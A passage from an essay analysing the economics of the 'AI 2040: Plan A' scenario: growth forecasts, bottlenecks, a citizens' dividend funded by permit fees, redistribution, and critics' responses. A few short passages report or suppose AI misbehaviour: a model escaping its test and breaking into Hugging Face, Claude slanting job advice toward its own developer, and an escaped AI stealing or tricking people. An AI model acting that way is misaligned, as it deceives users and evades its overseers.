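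Surveyed economists are even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists and AI experts how AI would affect the American economy. The economists gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run semi-autonomous laboratories. Respondents expected growth to stay close to its present rate, according to the summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, they predicted that growth would be 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

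The answer about rapid progress matters more here because it shows that these respondents don't expect slow growth merely because they expect weak AI. But they were judging an economy unlike any they had studied, and a survey can't show which of them had thought through what happens when machines make more machines.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a simulated "Tool World", in which AI helps people do their work, with an "Agent World", in which AI works autonomously. The researchers ran their growth model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). Agent World grew faster by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large.

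If the gap stayed at 3.8 points for 20 years, Agent World would end up only about twice as large, so a minority of runs with very fast growth probably account for much of the difference. RAND also assumes that developers solve alignment and that neither policy nor the transition causes large costs. Plan A tries to get alignment solved by accepting some of the costs that RAND leaves out. The simulation supports the view that autonomous AI is worth much more than AI as a tool, but its typical growth rate is far below the scenario's.

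Charles Jones, who worked on the Anthropic Institute's model, and Christopher Tonetti found in an early draft that faster growth from automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. They warned that these numbers were very preliminary, partly because they had used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines would take over tasks. The fastest of their later cases, in which progress everywhere resembles the rapid progress in computer chips, reaches growth of 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

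| Forecast | What it supposes | Yearly growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | A deal, with AI near the level of top experts | About 85% by 2032–33 | 13.5 months |
| *Plan A by AI 2040* | A deal with weaker limits | 30–60% | 1.5 to 2.6 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | All machines improve as chips have | 13% by 2040 | 5.7 years |
| Moll and Imas | Very capable AI that spreads slowly | 4–5% | 14 to 18 years |
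| Forecasting Research Institute | Extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% by 2050 | 20 years |

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over a decade, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, still well below what *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts. Korinek co-wrote both the review of full automation and the Anthropic Institute's paper.

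### The bottlenecks in dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, the tasks that can't be automated and may therefore limit an economy's productivity. For example, even if software writes itself, construction still has to wait for a building inspector to visit each site.

In economists' terms, weak links exist when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which means that plenty of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Suppose the elasticity is one-half, all tasks start out equally productive, and machines do a share *a* of them at almost no cost. If the displaced workers stay at home, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). If they all move into the remaining tasks, it can rise by 1/(1 − *a*)²:

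| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise if displaced workers stay at home | Largest rise if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

To reach the scenario's 200-fold rise, machines would need to do at least 93% of tasks if everyone kept working, and 99.5% if they didn't. The higher figure is probably closer, since most Americans in the scenario no longer have jobs by then. In a weak-links economy, the last few per cent of tasks matter more than all the others, because any that people still do hold back the rest of the economy. Economists who think AI will do most work can therefore still reject the boom.

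AI 2040: Plan A forecasts that AI and robots will do practically all jobs. That is a plausible reading of "outperforms the best experts", but some obstacles have little to do with ability. A patient may want a human nurse, the law may require a human judge, and land near a city centre stays scarce however many robots there are.

GDP growth also depends on what people buy, because it is roughly an average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by spending. Suppose automated goods account for 20% of spending and their output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy grows by almost 22%. If automated goods then become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, growth falls to about 7%, even though their output still doubles every year. Making something abundant can therefore reduce its effect on GDP growth. The scenario avoids this only if people keep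 finding new things to buy that machines can make, or if machines take over the services that people would otherwise spend their money on.

Limited investment could also slow growth. Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, forecasts explosive growth partly because the level of investment it calculates as best is so high. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* notes that this level was $25 trillion for AI in 2025, 50 times the amount pledged for OpenAI's Stargate project. Real investors don't know that a boom is coming, and they may lose their money if it doesn't. However, Epoch AI also warns against adding bottlenecks to a model until it gives the desired answer, and overall its researchers came to think that explosive growth was possible in more circumstances than they had expected.

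The economists' case is weaker on research. Moll and Imas include automated research among the conditions for explosive growth, but Trammell and Korinek find that automated production could raise growth dramatically without automated research. Even if all five conditions were necessary, Plan A might still meet the research condition, because it limits research into more capable AI but lets expert-level AIs work on medicine, materials and energy.

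On the evidence so far, 85% growth by 2032–33 looks very unlikely. It would require nearly complete automation, a robot industry thousands of times larger than today's and enormous investment, all before AI reaches the level meant to justify them. Growth of 10 to 30% later in the 2030s would require far less, though it would still be unprecedented. But the economists' lower figures also depend on people continuing to do some essential tasks, and none of the models or surveys shows that they will.

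### If AI spreads slowly

Plan A may be wrong about growth even if it is right about superintelligence, because new technology takes time to spread through an economy. Richard Ngo ends his critique of Plan A by doubting that AI will spread as fast as the scenario forecasts. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a reader who deploys AI systems for a living wrote that companies have to settle who is liable for mistakes, get a purchase approved, and discover knowledge that no one has written down. The reader says that businesses have hired more people to install models as the models have become more capable. New companies built around AI could replace the slow ones, but in the past that has taken decades.

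Mowshowitz calls this the strongest objection to the economic forecast. He thinks AI 2040 is optimistic "but not crazy", and he agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would hardly change what governments should do. He also says that with sufficiently advanced AI, diffusion "stops being an issue for long". The reader replied that everything depends on how long diffusion would remain an issue.

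Hashim and Mowshowitz are right about the main danger. An intelligence explosion could take place inside a few companies that already know how to use their own AI, and slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals and local governments, would do little to stop it. Some obstacles might slow down an AI that tried to seize power, since it would also need factories and robots. But an AI that had escaped human control wouldn't wait for purchases to be approved, and it could get much of what it needed by stealing or tricking people.

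Slower growth would make parts of the plan easier. Countries would not pull so far ahead of each other, a robot limit might be unnecessary for years, and each side would lose less if it had to destroy its new data centres. But slower growth would also reduce the shared wealth that helps keep the deal stable. The LessWrong reviewer thinks a shutdown would probably be less stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly. Plan A would have some of the same weakness if AI spread slowly.

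Slower growth would therefore weaken the promise of abundance more than it weakens the recommendation. At 4.5% a year, the economy would be 55% larger after ten years, rather than 200 times as large. That is good growth by historical standards, but far below the triple-digit growth that Alexander offers Tyler Cowen. Cowen might reasonably ask whether the economy could have grown faster without the deal. The break-even calculation also showed that, for people who are only moderately worried about AI, the delay is worthwhile only if the years of waiting are good ones.

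But slow diffusion would also reduce the economic loss from a pause, at least while the pause lasted. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". If they are right, businesses in the late 2030s would still be learning to use AI from the early 2030s, so they would lose little at first from a pause in new capabilities. If AI spreads slowly, then both the boom under Plan A and the loss from pausing would be smaller, and the case for the plan would have to rest mostly on safety.

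GDP may also miss some of the abundance AI creates, as Moll and Imas accept. A cheap drug that cured a common cancer might lower measured output by replacing years of expensive treatment. Alexander's cures could therefore arrive by 2035 in an economy growing at 5%. But new drugs have to pass trials in human patients, and even a billion AI researchers would have to wait five years to learn whether a patient stays healthy that long.

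## Who would receive the gains

An economy can grow 200-fold and still leave most people poor. Most households now live mainly on wages, and in AI 2040: Plan A wages disappear for nearly everyone within about a decade. Those people would prosper from the growth only if they received a share of the income the machines generated.

### How few people would work

About six in ten American adults have a job today. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez said that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37 in the scenario, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figure. Hamamoto rechecked the scenario in October and found that its employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. He also quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who objected to a fall to 12% by the end of the decade.

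These figures don't form a consistent series, because employment would have to double between 2037 and 2038. They may cover different populations or come from different versions of the scenario, which the authors were still correcting in September. By any of these figures, more than four in five adults have no job.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI takes over desk jobs first. According to a passage quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, companies run 60 million AI agents by 2033, continuously and at 20 times human speed. That equals the thinking time of 1.2 billion people who never sleep, several times the American workforce. Robots then take over physical work. Hamamoto reports that the share of all work done by machines, weighted by its economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035. Kokotajlo expects a few jobs, such as making things by hand, to survive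 because customers want a human to do them.

### The citizens' dividend

Plan A funds payments to people with the fees companies pay for chip and robot permits. The blogger Buteau says governments auction these permits, and Benzinga quotes the scenario as saying that "the majority of compute and robot permit fees" goes to all American adults.

The fees could plausibly cover the first payment of $45,000 a person in 2032. Paying about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. If companies bought permits for the scenario's 80 million robots at about $200,000 each, they would pay $16 trillion, before counting any fees for chips. But if a permit lasted for the life of the robot, the government would have to sell many new permits every year to maintain this revenue.

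The later payments are much larger, but published figures for them differ. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto repeated those numbers in July and later corrected them. He reports that in the current scenario the dividend rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, and everyone has an income of at least $10 million by 2040. Alexander's figures may come from an earlier draft.

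In his version, the dividend rises 64-fold in two years, doubling every four months. An economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold in that time. The dividend can outpace the economy because the government ties it to compute, so each person's payment grows as the country builds more chips. Alexander explains that the prices of most other goods are collapsing, so a promise in ordinary dollars would be hard to interpret.

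Even so, the link to compute doesn't fully explain his figures. Compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, or 25-fold in two years. To get from 25-fold to 64-fold, other goods would have to become about 60% cheaper relative to compute. That would be strange while compute was becoming plentiful faster than almost anything else.

The current figures are easier to explain. The dividend rises 22-fold in three years, from $45,000 to $1 million. If the economy grows by 85% a year, output rises 6.3-fold in that time, while the machines' share of the work rises a little more than fourfold. Multiplying the two gives a 27-fold rise in the value of the machines' work, so the dividend could grow 22-fold without taking a larger share of what the machines produce.

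The dividend would take a much larger share of the economy, though. Paying a million dollars a year to each of 270 million adults would total $270 trillion a year, almost nine times America's present GDP. If GDP doubled to $60 trillion by 2032 and then grew 85% a year for three years, it would reach $380 trillion. The dividend would take about 70% of that, compared with 20% in 2032.

A dividend of a million dollars a year is difficult to reconcile with the boom itself, because an economy growing that fast has to put much of its output into new factories, chips and robots. Both are possible if people save and invest most of their dividend, as many people with that income probably would, but they would then be spending far less than a million. Hamamoto notes that the authors are unsure of the exact sums. They are confident only that AI would let governments build up something like enormous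 sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds like the one Norway has for its oil money.

### What a million dollars would buy

All these sums are in 2025 dollars, adjusted for what Alexander calls "extreme deflation". If prices halve, a payment of $10,000 buys what $20,000 used to buy, so economists count it as $20,000. This adjustment is harder in the scenario because prices don't all fall together. According to a footnote Hamamoto cites, office work and manufactured goods become very cheap, while land and other things that nobody can make more of become more expensive.

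Suppose a household in 2025 spent 80% of its money on things that machines will later make and 20% on land, mostly through its rent or mortgage. Suppose also that by 2035 the machine-made things cost a twentieth as much and land costs three times as much. The household's old purchases would then cost 64% of what they did in 2025, so $640,000 in 2035 would count as $1 million in 2025 dollars. That sum could buy machine-made goods that would have cost $12.8 million in 2025, but only as much land as $213,000 would have bought then.

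The typical American could have as many clothes, cars and online tutors as they wanted, and a new apartment built by robots. A house by a popular beach might remain unaffordable, because other bidders would have the same million-dollar income. Human help would also be expensive, since few people with that income would nurse a stranger or wait tables for today's wages.

The early years look harder than the later ones. In 2032, prices would have had less time to fall, and an engineer who lost a $90,000 salary would have to live on half of it. If AI took jobs faster than Plan A predicts, or the fees arrived more slowly, many people might be out of work for several years before they benefited from the abundance.

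### People outside the United States

People outside the United States would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Benzinga puts their number at about four billion adults, leaving out China because it has its own AI boom. In 2035, an American would get more than 100 times as much as someone in Kenya or Brazil. The 94% of recipients who live abroad would get about 12% of the money paid out that year.

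The payments would still matter a great deal to poor people. India's yearly output per person is now less than a third of $9,000, and the same fall in prices would make the money go further. But the AI Futures Project also says, in its footnote on 200-fold growth, that the dividend would raise the world's average real wealth by as much. That average would mostly reflect gains in the countries that own the machines.

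The treaty in AI 2040: Plan A also divides compute and robots unequally, giving the most to the countries that could cause the most trouble if they were left out. According to Hamamoto, countries other than the United States and China share 45% of the world's total, and most of that goes to those with nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories, such as Britain, Pakistan and Taiwan. A country with none of these would depend on what American voters were willing to send.

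In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and says planning for it should start now. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the wealth from AI. Starting now makes sense if countries share the gains according to bargaining power, because poor countries have more of it while rich countries still want their workers and goods.

### Citizens whose work nobody needs

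Kokotajlo fears that something similar could happen inside a country, and he calls citizens without work "mouths to feed". A dividend would replace their wages, but it wouldn't make the government need them. He told 80,000 Hours that people also have influence because they can move abroad, though other countries might not want people without useful skills either.

The dividend also makes most people more dependent on the government, because it becomes their main source of income. A reader of Astral Codex Ten predicted that if AI took all the jobs, everyone would be "poor and dependent on government dole". Plan A addresses the poverty, but the dependence is harder to deal with, because the government could threaten to stop paying people the million dollars.

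Kokotajlo therefore offers the dividend as one part of a package, along with research transparency, audits that respect people's privacy, and AI tools that keep voters informed and help them oversee their leaders. Spreading the work among many companies is also important, because if one to three companies did all of it, they could use their wealth and chatbots to sway elections. Kokotajlo compares a market of many similar AIs, whose training methods are published, to food with an ingredients label.

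He mentioned an experiment with Anthropic's model Claude to show why the label matters. Researchers described two jobs, one better paid and the other closer to the person's passion, and asked Claude which to take. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job if the employer was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and it also picked out research papers that supported its advice. The effect was small, but a similar slant in favour of a politician, across millions of conversations, could change an election result. Outsiders would have a better chance of finding the slant if companies had to publish their training methods, and users could switch if there were many rival products.

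The scenario in AI 2040: Plan A also includes the invention of reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s. Voters then press politicians to answer questions under them about what they have done and what they plan to do. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead use the detectors to find and remove disloyal officials, while never submitting to them themselves. He would still allow the detectors, because a ban might leave secret government projects as the only ones using them.

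These measures protect people against deception and monopoly, which makes their votes count for more, but they don't give a government any new reason to need its citizens. Oil states are a rough parallel, because their governments can also live on income that requires little work from most of the population. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, saves the money for the public. In many oil states that were never democracies, the rulers have kept much of it. This suggests the dividend could last if strong institutions were in place before the money arrived. In the scenario, the dividend starts while about half of adults still have jobs and could strike for it. By 2037, people trying to defend it would have little leverage beyond their votes.

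Epoch AI compared proposals for sharing wealth after AGI and found that they differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. Plan A, which gives citizens cash while the state keeps control of the permits, largely passes over this choice. It could instead give each citizen permits to rent out to companies. To take these away, a hostile government would have to confiscate property from millions of people, which is more visible than cutting a payment but still possible. People might also sell their permits cheaply in a bad year and have nothing afterwards.

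### Daily life in the late 2030s

When Rodriguez asked whether people would experience these years positively, Kokotajlo said, "Oh, no." He expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary" and thinks it could turn out very good or very bad depending on policy. He thinks people would probably be happy about the wealth, but he is unsure about the social change.

He expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around disputes nobody has thought of yet. Many old ideologies would be replaced by new ones, some based on ideas from AIs. He points out that the Industrial Revolution changed people's religion and politics as well as their incomes. This time the change would be faster, but it wouldn't keep pace with AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, because people would still need time to make up their minds, even with AI assistants' advice.

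Rodriguez found the prospect exciting, but said she also felt "viscerally terrified" for her children. She raised the objection that the plan is called a slowdown but would still be extremely fast to live through. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said that if everyone was really scared and life had become too chaotic, governments should make the pause longer.

A longer pause in AI capabilities wouldn't bring many jobs back, because companies would keep installing the AIs and robots they already had. To protect jobs, governments would have to lower the limit on new machines, which would shrink the boom and the fees that pay for the dividend. Pethokoukis doubts that people would accept such low employment. If he is right, voters who hated their new lives could elect a president who promised to end the deal, putting the treaty at risk as well as the dividend.

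### Sharing when growth is slower

Other economists assume much lower growth than Plan A does, and some of them consider sharing the gains manageable. In September 2026, Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* explained that workers' total income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it, so workers as a group can earn more while their share falls, as long as GDP grows fast enough.

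The post compares a future with AI to a baseline in which the economy grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 10%, the economy after ten years is a little more than twice as large as in the baseline, so workers would need only 28% of GDP to earn the same amount. In the post's most extreme case, their share falls to 22.9%. The government could close that gap by transferring 5.3% of GDP to workers, a smaller share than federal payroll taxes now raise.

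The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The table applies the same method to a range of rates and keeps labour's share at 22.9%.

| Yearly growth with AI | Share of GDP workers need to break even after ten years | Transfer needed if they receive 22.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 31.5% of GDP |
| 4.5% | 47% | 24% of GDP |
| 10% | 28% | 5.3% of GDP |
| 15% | 18% | None |

If labour's share fell that far at the roughly 4.5% growth that Moll and Imas expect, the government would have to transfer about a quarter of GDP, more than it now collects in all federal taxes. Such a large fall may be unlikely at that growth rate, since AI that could displace most workers would probably raise growth by more. In the post's pessimistic case, AI adds little to growth but displaces few people, and the transfer is only 2.7% of GDP. Marginal Revolution concedes that redistribution would become very difficult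 if labour's share fell dramatically while growth stayed ordinary.

Workers as a group can also break even while most of them lose their jobs. After three years of 85% growth, they would need only about 10% of GDP to match what they would have earned without AI. In Plan A, people still do 15% of the work in 2035. If all work, human and machine, earned 60% of GDP as it does in the post, people would earn 9%. Total wages would hardly have fallen, but they would go to the minority who still had jobs. The post warns that some workers could suffer big losses even when the total holds up. In Plan A, most of the population would suffer such losses, so a transfer that only kept total wages level would not solve the main problem.

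A negative income tax pays individuals whose income is below a set threshold a fixed share of the gap. If the threshold were $40,000 and the rate 50%, someone with no income would receive $20,000 and someone earning $20,000 would receive $10,000. Google DeepMind's research paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy with no human work. It recommends building policy around this tax, with some industrial policy in support. A system of several software agents made the comparison, so the rankings are only as reliable as the agents' judgement.

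The essay *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies by how each would affect people's welfare, how much agency and democratic power it would give them, whether it would hold up in different futures, and how easily governments could introduce it. Imas expects growth of 4 to 5%, which may be one reason he wants policies that don't depend on a boom.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) reach a similar view in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They examine how different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for the owners of capital would affect the federal debt. They also consider changing how capital is taxed and owned, and helping people who lose their jobs. Because the effects of AI are uncertain, they think policies that work in many futures would be especially valuable.

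The citizens' dividend does badly by that standard. A permit is valuable only when companies want more machines than the limit allows. If the economy grew by 4.5% a year and robots remained clumsy, hardly anyone would pay $200,000 for a permit to own one. The dividend might then be close to nothing, even if AI had already put millions of office workers out of work. A negative income tax would start paying those people as soon as their incomes fell, and would cost little if AI displaced few of them.

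But the government would still have to raise the money for a negative income tax. It now relies mainly on taxing work, which would bring in less as wages disappeared. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue when AI displaces human labour. Marginal Revolution also favours a consumption tax, because it reaches people who live on profits and accumulated wealth.

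Korinek and Lockwood think even this might fail later, if AI systems came to use a growing share of resources themselves and human spending became a small part of the economy. Governments would then have to tax the AIs, which the paper likens to harvesting. Taking too much from a growing machine economy would leave less to share later, just as overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed. The right rate depends on how patient people are. Plan A's dividend, at roughly 70% of GDP in 2035, would take a very large amount out of the economy unless people reinvested most of it.

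Permit fees have one advantage over an ordinary tax on robots, which would discourage companies from building them. Under Plan A, the treaty already fixes the number of machines, so charging for permits wouldn't reduce it unless the price was too high to sell all the permits. A government unsure how fast AI would advance could start with a negative income tax funded by a consumption tax, and add a dividend if the permits turned out to be worth something.

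## How audiences responded, and whether optimism persuades

When Alexander introduced Plan A, he offered its wealth to Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen by name. The little evidence available suggests that neither was persuaded. Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the plan, noticed that Cowen had reposted Maxwell Tabarrok's dismissal of it, though a repost is not always an endorsement. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Andreessen's venture capital firm helped spread a wave of attacks on AI safety advocates in September, but these attacks were on the safety movement in general.

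### What readers liked and doubted

Much of the praise that Mowshowitz reproduces came from people who already worked on AI safety, and they mostly welcomed having a plan at all. Buck Shlegeris called it the best summary of the possible plans for preventing catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish wrote that the situation was pretty dire but that people could change course. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that the plan was a fair picture of a very hard problem. One reader responded to the hopeful tone, writing "Finally, a positive path", but none of these people mentioned the growth figures.

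Boaz Barak's response is more telling because he works at OpenAI, and Plan A would make the company publish nearly all its research. He didn't agree with everything in the plan, but he loved its push for transparency and diffusion. He contrasted this with the idea that safety means locking information down and keeping the best models for AI companies, governments and chosen partners. Spreading access to AI and knowledge about it is a different attraction from a million-dollar dividend.

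Vitalik Buterin also liked how the plan distributes power. He noted that some kinds of pause would let a few governments or companies cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. Mutually assured compute destruction would instead let any of a few parties shut down computing for everyone, including itself, which he considered a big improvement. He also welcomed the plan as friendly to open-source AI, though it is only partly so. Companies would have to publish their methods, but after 2030 they could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

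Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks people's reactions to such proposals depend on whether they most fear AIs taking over, companies taking over, or governments abusing their power. Mowshowitz replied that reactions should depend mostly on whether someone expects superintelligence. If either is right, the promise of prosperity probably won't change many minds. If Krier is right, people who fear governments might dislike the dividend, because it would make most households depend on the state.

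Some readers doubted the whole scenario because of the wealth it promised. Mowshowitz lists "way too optimistic" economic projections among the ten main criticisms of Plan A. He also guesses that lower growth figures would "probably" have helped the scenario spread. His guess carries some weight because he wanted people to take the plan seriously.

Others weren't sure whom the document was for. One reader doubted that it would persuade anyone who works in ordinary politics, since politicians neither know nor care about some of its stranger topics, such as acausal trade (cooperation between parties that can't communicate). Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that it would raise the authors' standing as advisers. This reader thought Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*. A third thought the name was clever, because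 politicians will soon look for a comprehensive plan and this one is already called Plan A.

If AI 2040: Plan A is mainly meant for officials and their staff, the promise of wealth may matter more in negotiating a deal than in winning public support. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, however good the economics. Others thought that China would never accept a deal that kept it behind the United States, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agreed that there might be no terms both sides would accept. But he thought a deal offered large gains, and that people often find a way to trade when the gains are large enough. Those gains could persuade a government even if its voters had never heard of the boom.

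### The charge of authoritarianism

The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a civil liberties objection that economic growth would not resolve. He listed the scenario's main restrictions and concluded that they violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepted that the authors meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he called their actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said that many good intentions had ended that way in the twentieth century.

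Naam favours some regulation, including more transparency and third-party audits. He told critics he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could suddenly improve very fast, that people could lose control of it, and that it might be inclined to act against them. He did not list higher growth as a reason. Promises of economic gains will not persuade someone who thinks a government has no right to the power it would be given.

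Mowshowitz thanked Naam for engaging with the details, but argued that Naam was comparing Plan A with an imaginary alternative in which AI races ahead without major restrictions and nothing goes badly wrong. Naam had called for a free, private and decentralised society with checks and balances. Mowshowitz wants that too, but saw no proposal for keeping it once AIs are far more capable than people. He thought it was hyperbole to compare limits on computing to the worst governments in history, because free countries already restrict medicine, building and much else.

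He also pointed to Covid-19, when governments kept people at home and handed out trillions in cash over a disease with a low single-digit percent chance of killing those who caught it. Limits on data centres look mild by comparison. But the example also supports Naam, because it shows that a free country in an emergency can quickly accept controls that voters would have rejected a few months earlier. Mowshowitz was surprised that some of them stayed in place with no clear end.

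Alexander answered the critics at length in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on his blog. He compared the plan's rules for AI chips with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Both require factories and their direct customers to register with the government and accept inspections. The rules for medicines annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they haven't created a police state. He estimated that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are, and might raise chip prices by a few per cent.

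The rules would mostly not apply to ordinary laptops and phones. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. By the scenario's estimate, training a leading AI on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which not even a government could do secretly. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled from today's level, governments might tax them or require chips that can't train AI.

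Alexander concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is "a genuine cost to freedom", but thinks the loss may be small, since a model that cost $10 billion to train in 2030 might be too expensive to give away. Rivals could still use the leaders' published research, and the authors expect this to produce about ten companies, across three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander is less confident, and worries that a less idealistic government could pass the ban, which concentrates power, without the compulsory sharing meant to balance it.

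Alexander also accuses Plan A's critics of inconsistency. In January 2026 the Trump administration quietly made AI chipmakers check their customers' identities and security, and he knows of no current critic of the plan who objected. OpenAI staff already read some users' conversations and debate whether to tell the police, while Plan A would stop consumer AI companies from keeping the data. These examples show that people notice controls in an ambitious plan and overlook similar ones in routine rules, but not that either kind is harmless.

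The Xanax comparison works well for today's chip industry, but Plan A describes a different economy. In its scenario, machines do most of the work by 2035, and nobody can add more of them without a permit. Rules that affect a few dozen companies in 2026 would then determine how much almost every business could produce. The officials who issued the permits would also control the fund that pays most people's income. A faster boom would give a government more power through these rules, so the promise of wealth strengthens Naam's objection.

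Naam's concern about free speech also needs a better answer than Alexander gives. Inspecting a data centre is much like inspecting a pharmacy, but drug companies don't have to publish all their research as it happens, and a law against training a model in order to give it away is closer to a limit on publishing than to a safety inspection. Alexander's best defence is that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan before 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be easier to judge, and until then he asks only for cheap, reversible steps. That is close to Naam's condition that he would need to see evidence first.

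### The odds of adoption

At the launch, the AI Futures Project called Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". By late July, its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group thought it worth recommending the best course even to people unlikely to take the advice.

Kokotajlo soon became slightly more hopeful. In a Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. The remaining 62% covers all other outcomes, including a short American slowdown, sabotage of China's programme and a complete shutdown. These numbers are personal judgements, so a rise of three points doesn't mean much. The ten-point fall for Plan D is more interesting,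 because he now thought a full-speed race only slightly more likely than his own plan.

Frazier linked the change to the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test and broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo also told him he was greatly encouraged by a July petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo summed up their position as "How about not plan D?" His estimates moved because of an alarming event and the response from people in the industry. He didn't mention anyone who had come to support slowing AI because of the wealth it would bring.

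### What research on persuasion suggests

In July, Semafor's Reed Albergotti wondered whether optimism about AI and prosperity might be a better sales pitch than fear. Researchers could test this directly by describing Plan A to randomly chosen groups, starting with the danger for some and the wealth for others, and then asking who supports the deal. Psychologists have compared messages of this kind in public health for decades, and their research offers a rougher guide.

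Frightening messages usually persuade people to some extent. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message would score above the average of those who didn't. The effect was larger when the message also described something people could do, and the paper found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired.

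Whether a message stresses gains or losses matters much less. A gain-framed message tells people they will stay healthy if they follow advice, and a loss-framed one tells them they will fall ill if they don't. O'Keefe and Jensen reviewed 93 studies of disease-prevention messages in 2007 and found a slight advantage for gains, a correlation of 0.03. That explains about a thousandth of the variation in how people responded, and most of the advantage seemed to come from messages about dental care.

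These results transfer only partly to Plan A. People who fear lung cancer can act on that fear themselves by stopping smoking, but readers who fear superintelligence can't sign a treaty with China. Health campaigns also usually rely on facts that their audience accepts. Many readers dispute both the danger and the boom in Plan A, so emphasising either could lose some of them. Finally, a gain frame in these studies changes only how the same advice and facts are presented, whereas a campaign for Plan A built on prosperity would add the claim that the economy will grow by 85% a year, which most economists reject.

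The finding about giving people something to do is probably the most relevant. It fits the praise from readers who were already frightened and were glad to see a worked-out response. It also fits a complaint about the year's most widely read AI warning, in which the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said in September that AI could kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what people should do about it. Plan A answers that question, so a plan may help a warning persuade people even if they don't believe the plan's economic forecast.

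### Fear takes over in September

Coxon trained new models at Anthropic. He had left OpenAI earlier in the year because he expected Anthropic to care more about safety. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate's newsletter. His message was almost entirely about danger. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported his view that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of the race.

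Coxon's posts seem to have spread much further than Plan A's vision of abundance. They had 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that AI's salience, or how much the issue is on people's minds, had risen more in a week than in the whole previous year. Many lawmakers then called for regulation.

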